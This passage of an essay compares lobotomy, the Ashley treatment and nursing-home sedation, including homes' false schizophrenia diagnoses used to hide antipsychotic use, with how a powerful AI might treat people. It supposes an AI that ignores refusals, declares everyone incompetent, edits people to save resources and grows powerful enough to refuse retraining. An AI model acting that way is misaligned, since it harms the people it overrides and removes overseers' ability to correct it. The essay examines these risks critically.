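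Part of the reported fall in antipsychotic use is not real. Consumer Voice's *Advocate Letter in Support of Antipsychotic Quality Measure* (2026) notes that schizophrenia diagnoses rose sharply while reported drug use declined. HHS OIG's companion report, *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia*, found homes making false diagnoses to hide their misuse of the drugs and improve their ratings. Some prescribing may also have moved to drugs that CMS did not monitor, such as the mood-stabilising epilepsy drugs discussed in *Prescribing Trends and Associated Outcomes of Antiepileptic Drugs and Other Psychotropic Medications*.

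CMS has since improved its count by checking the homes' own reports against insurance claims. According to CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), the new method raises the national rate of antipsychotic use from 14.64% to 16.98%. CMS scheduled the new figure to appear on its public website from January 2026. The 2011 figure used the old method, so nobody can say exactly how much use has fallen since then. Regulation probably did reduce the use of antipsychotics, but homes also responded by learning to make their use look lower than it was.

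Relatives can object on a resident's behalf, but their position is often weak. *Drugs Are Widely Used To Sedate Dementia Patients* (Rau, 2026) describes families who must agree to the drugs or risk having the home evict their relative, and consent given under that pressure is worthless. Other homes don't ask the family at all. AARP's *Deadly Drugs Misused In U.S. Nursing Facilities* describes Bobby Glenn Tweed, a vigorous 78-year-old with dementia whose home gave him psychotropic drugs without his family's consent. He died within months of arriving, and his family won damages. The inspector general has urged CMS to ensure that residents and families are fully informed about the drugs, but CMS has not yet acted on the recommendation.

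### What held carers back?

The three practices met different kinds of resistance, and none of the restraints was reliable.

| | Lobotomy | Ashley's treatment | Sedation in nursing homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The patient's own objections** | Little apparent effect | None possible | Staff sometimes treated them as symptoms |
| **Consent rules** | Came mostly after the decline | Parents agreed, but the hospital skipped the court | Exist, but homes break them |
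| **Better alternatives** | Drugs largely replaced the surgery | Disputed | Often available, but take staff time |
| **Outside power** | Critical doctors and public opinion | A state watchdog, afterwards | Inspectors, public ratings and lawsuits |

The row on alternatives gives some reason for hope about AI. Carers gave up lobotomy when they had something easier, and a powerful AI could invent many ways of relieving distress without taking anything away from anyone. But the alternative has to be easier for whoever is in charge. Pouring water from a cup was kinder than drugging a woman, but staff who knew it worked still didn't make it routine. If editing people remained the easiest option for an AI, the existence of better options would not be enough to stop it.

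In an online debate about whether AIs would be slightly kind, which followed Christiano's exchange with Soares, one contributor argued that human care became as good as it is because the people receiving it had power of their own. In this account, people did not learn to care well for others through evolution or private reflection. Generations of people who had suffered from bad care pushed back, scientists and philosophers learned from their complaints, and carers accepted the changes partly because the people in their care could force them to. The contributor suggested that a medieval person with a superintelligence's powers would probably make their own loved ones miserable. On this view, an AI that had never faced such resistance would care about humans as humans care about animals, and might take apart whatever it valued in them and reassemble it as something no longer human.

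The history of these practices fits this argument only partly. Lobotomy patients had no power to force change, and chlorpromazine did more than their complaints to end the surgery. European hens had no power either, yet they got nest boxes. Better care can evidently come from invention, or from the sympathy of people who have nothing to fear from those they help.

The argument is stronger if it doesn't require patients to hold the power themselves. Other doctors criticised lobotomy, a watchdog took up Ashley's case, and Tweed's family went to court. All of them could put pressure on the carers, who lived under the same laws and depended on the same public. In a world controlled by one AI, anyone who might take a patient's side would be as powerless as the patient. Several AIs of similar power might restrain one another, but only if at least one of them cared enough about people to object.

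Developers can currently correct AI systems by rewarding some answers in training and penalising others, and they do this far more often than patients ever corrected their doctors. The contributor doubted that this feedback would be as accurate as what people gave one another over centuries. Sharma and colleagues' finding that users sometimes give high ratings to misleading conversations supports this doubt. The feedback also has to succeed before the AI becomes powerful enough to refuse retraining, whereas human carers never reached a point after which nobody could correct them.

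### Would an AI judge everyone incompetent?

A list of notorious practices like these is bound to make carers look bad. More than half a million people lived in American public mental hospitals in the mid-1950s, and most of them never had a lobotomy. Parents all over the world look after babies, who cannot refuse anything, without redesigning them. Carers who did alter people usually chose those who had been declared, or simply assumed, unable to decide for themselves. Adults regarded as competent have been much better protected, which counts against using these cases to predict how people in general will be treated.

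It would be less reassuring if an AI put everyone in the unprotected group. The danger comes from an AI more like Christiano's helper, which drops a plan when people object, provided it thinks they understand what they are objecting to. An AI that gave refusals no weight would have no need to sort people this way. Human carers respect most adults' refusals but overrule a man with advanced dementia who refuses to eat. A sufficiently capable AI might see little difference between that man's understanding and his doctor's, and overrule them both.

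The best reply is that a person is competent to decide if she understands the decision well enough, even if someone else understands it better. A surgeon understands an operation far better than the patient does, but the patient still decides, as long as she can understand what it would do to her and weigh that against what she cares about. A widow can understand that an edit would stop her grieving for her husband without knowing how the edit works, and building an AI that understands everything better than she does would not make her less competent to refuse it.

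The threshold for being able to consent may reasonably be higher when a decision is more complicated or dangerous, and some redesigns might be so strange that no human could understand them well enough to agree. But that would not be a reason to go ahead without agreement. When a patient can't decide, doctors usually consider what she wanted earlier and what would be best for her, and they put off whatever can wait. People have left an extensive record of what they want, and it is hard to think of an emergency in which an AI would have to redesign them before they had time to understand the proposal.

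Even if an AI were right that all humans are incompetent, that wouldn't justify altering them to save itself trouble. Medicare's ban on chemical restraints protects nursing home residents even when they can't consent to anything. An AI that edited people so that they needed fewer resources would be doing what the ban forbids.

These replies are good, but they mainly concern the verdict, and an AI might not act on them. An AI trained on human writing would know that people treat competence as a threshold, and one that had really absorbed its developers' stated aims would respect people's decisions about their own lives. But the medical directors who made false diagnoses presumably knew what schizophrenia was too, and they made them because a diagnosis benefited the home once CMS had exempted residents with schizophrenia from its count.

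A rule that protected only competent people would also tempt an AI to declare people incompetent. In the earlier example with invented numbers, editing one person saved 98 units of resources, and declaring her incompetent might take almost none. Human institutions reduce this temptation by letting a court or an independent doctor review the finding. Letting other humans decide who is competent would reduce it for an AI too, as long as the AI accepted their decisions.
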